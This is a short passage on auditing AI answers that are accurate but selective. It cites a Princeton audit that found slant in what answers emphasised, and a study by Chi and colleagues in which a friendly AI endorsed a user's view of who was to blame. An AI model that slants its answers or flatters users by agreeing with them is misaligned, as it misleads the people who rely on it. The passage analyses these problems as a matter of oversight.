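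The boundary is hardest to draw where an answer is accurate but selective. The slant in the Princeton audit was mostly in emphasis, so a check on each factual statement might have found nothing wrong. A friendly tone is a matter of style, but the friend's replies in the study by Chi and colleagues also endorsed the poster's view of who was to blame. A check for such cases has to compare what answers to different users include and leave out, and someone has to decide which omissions matter. A pharmacist can decide that for a drug dose, but for a Senate race the decision is political, and neither the company's staff nor the individual user has an obvious right to make it for everyone.
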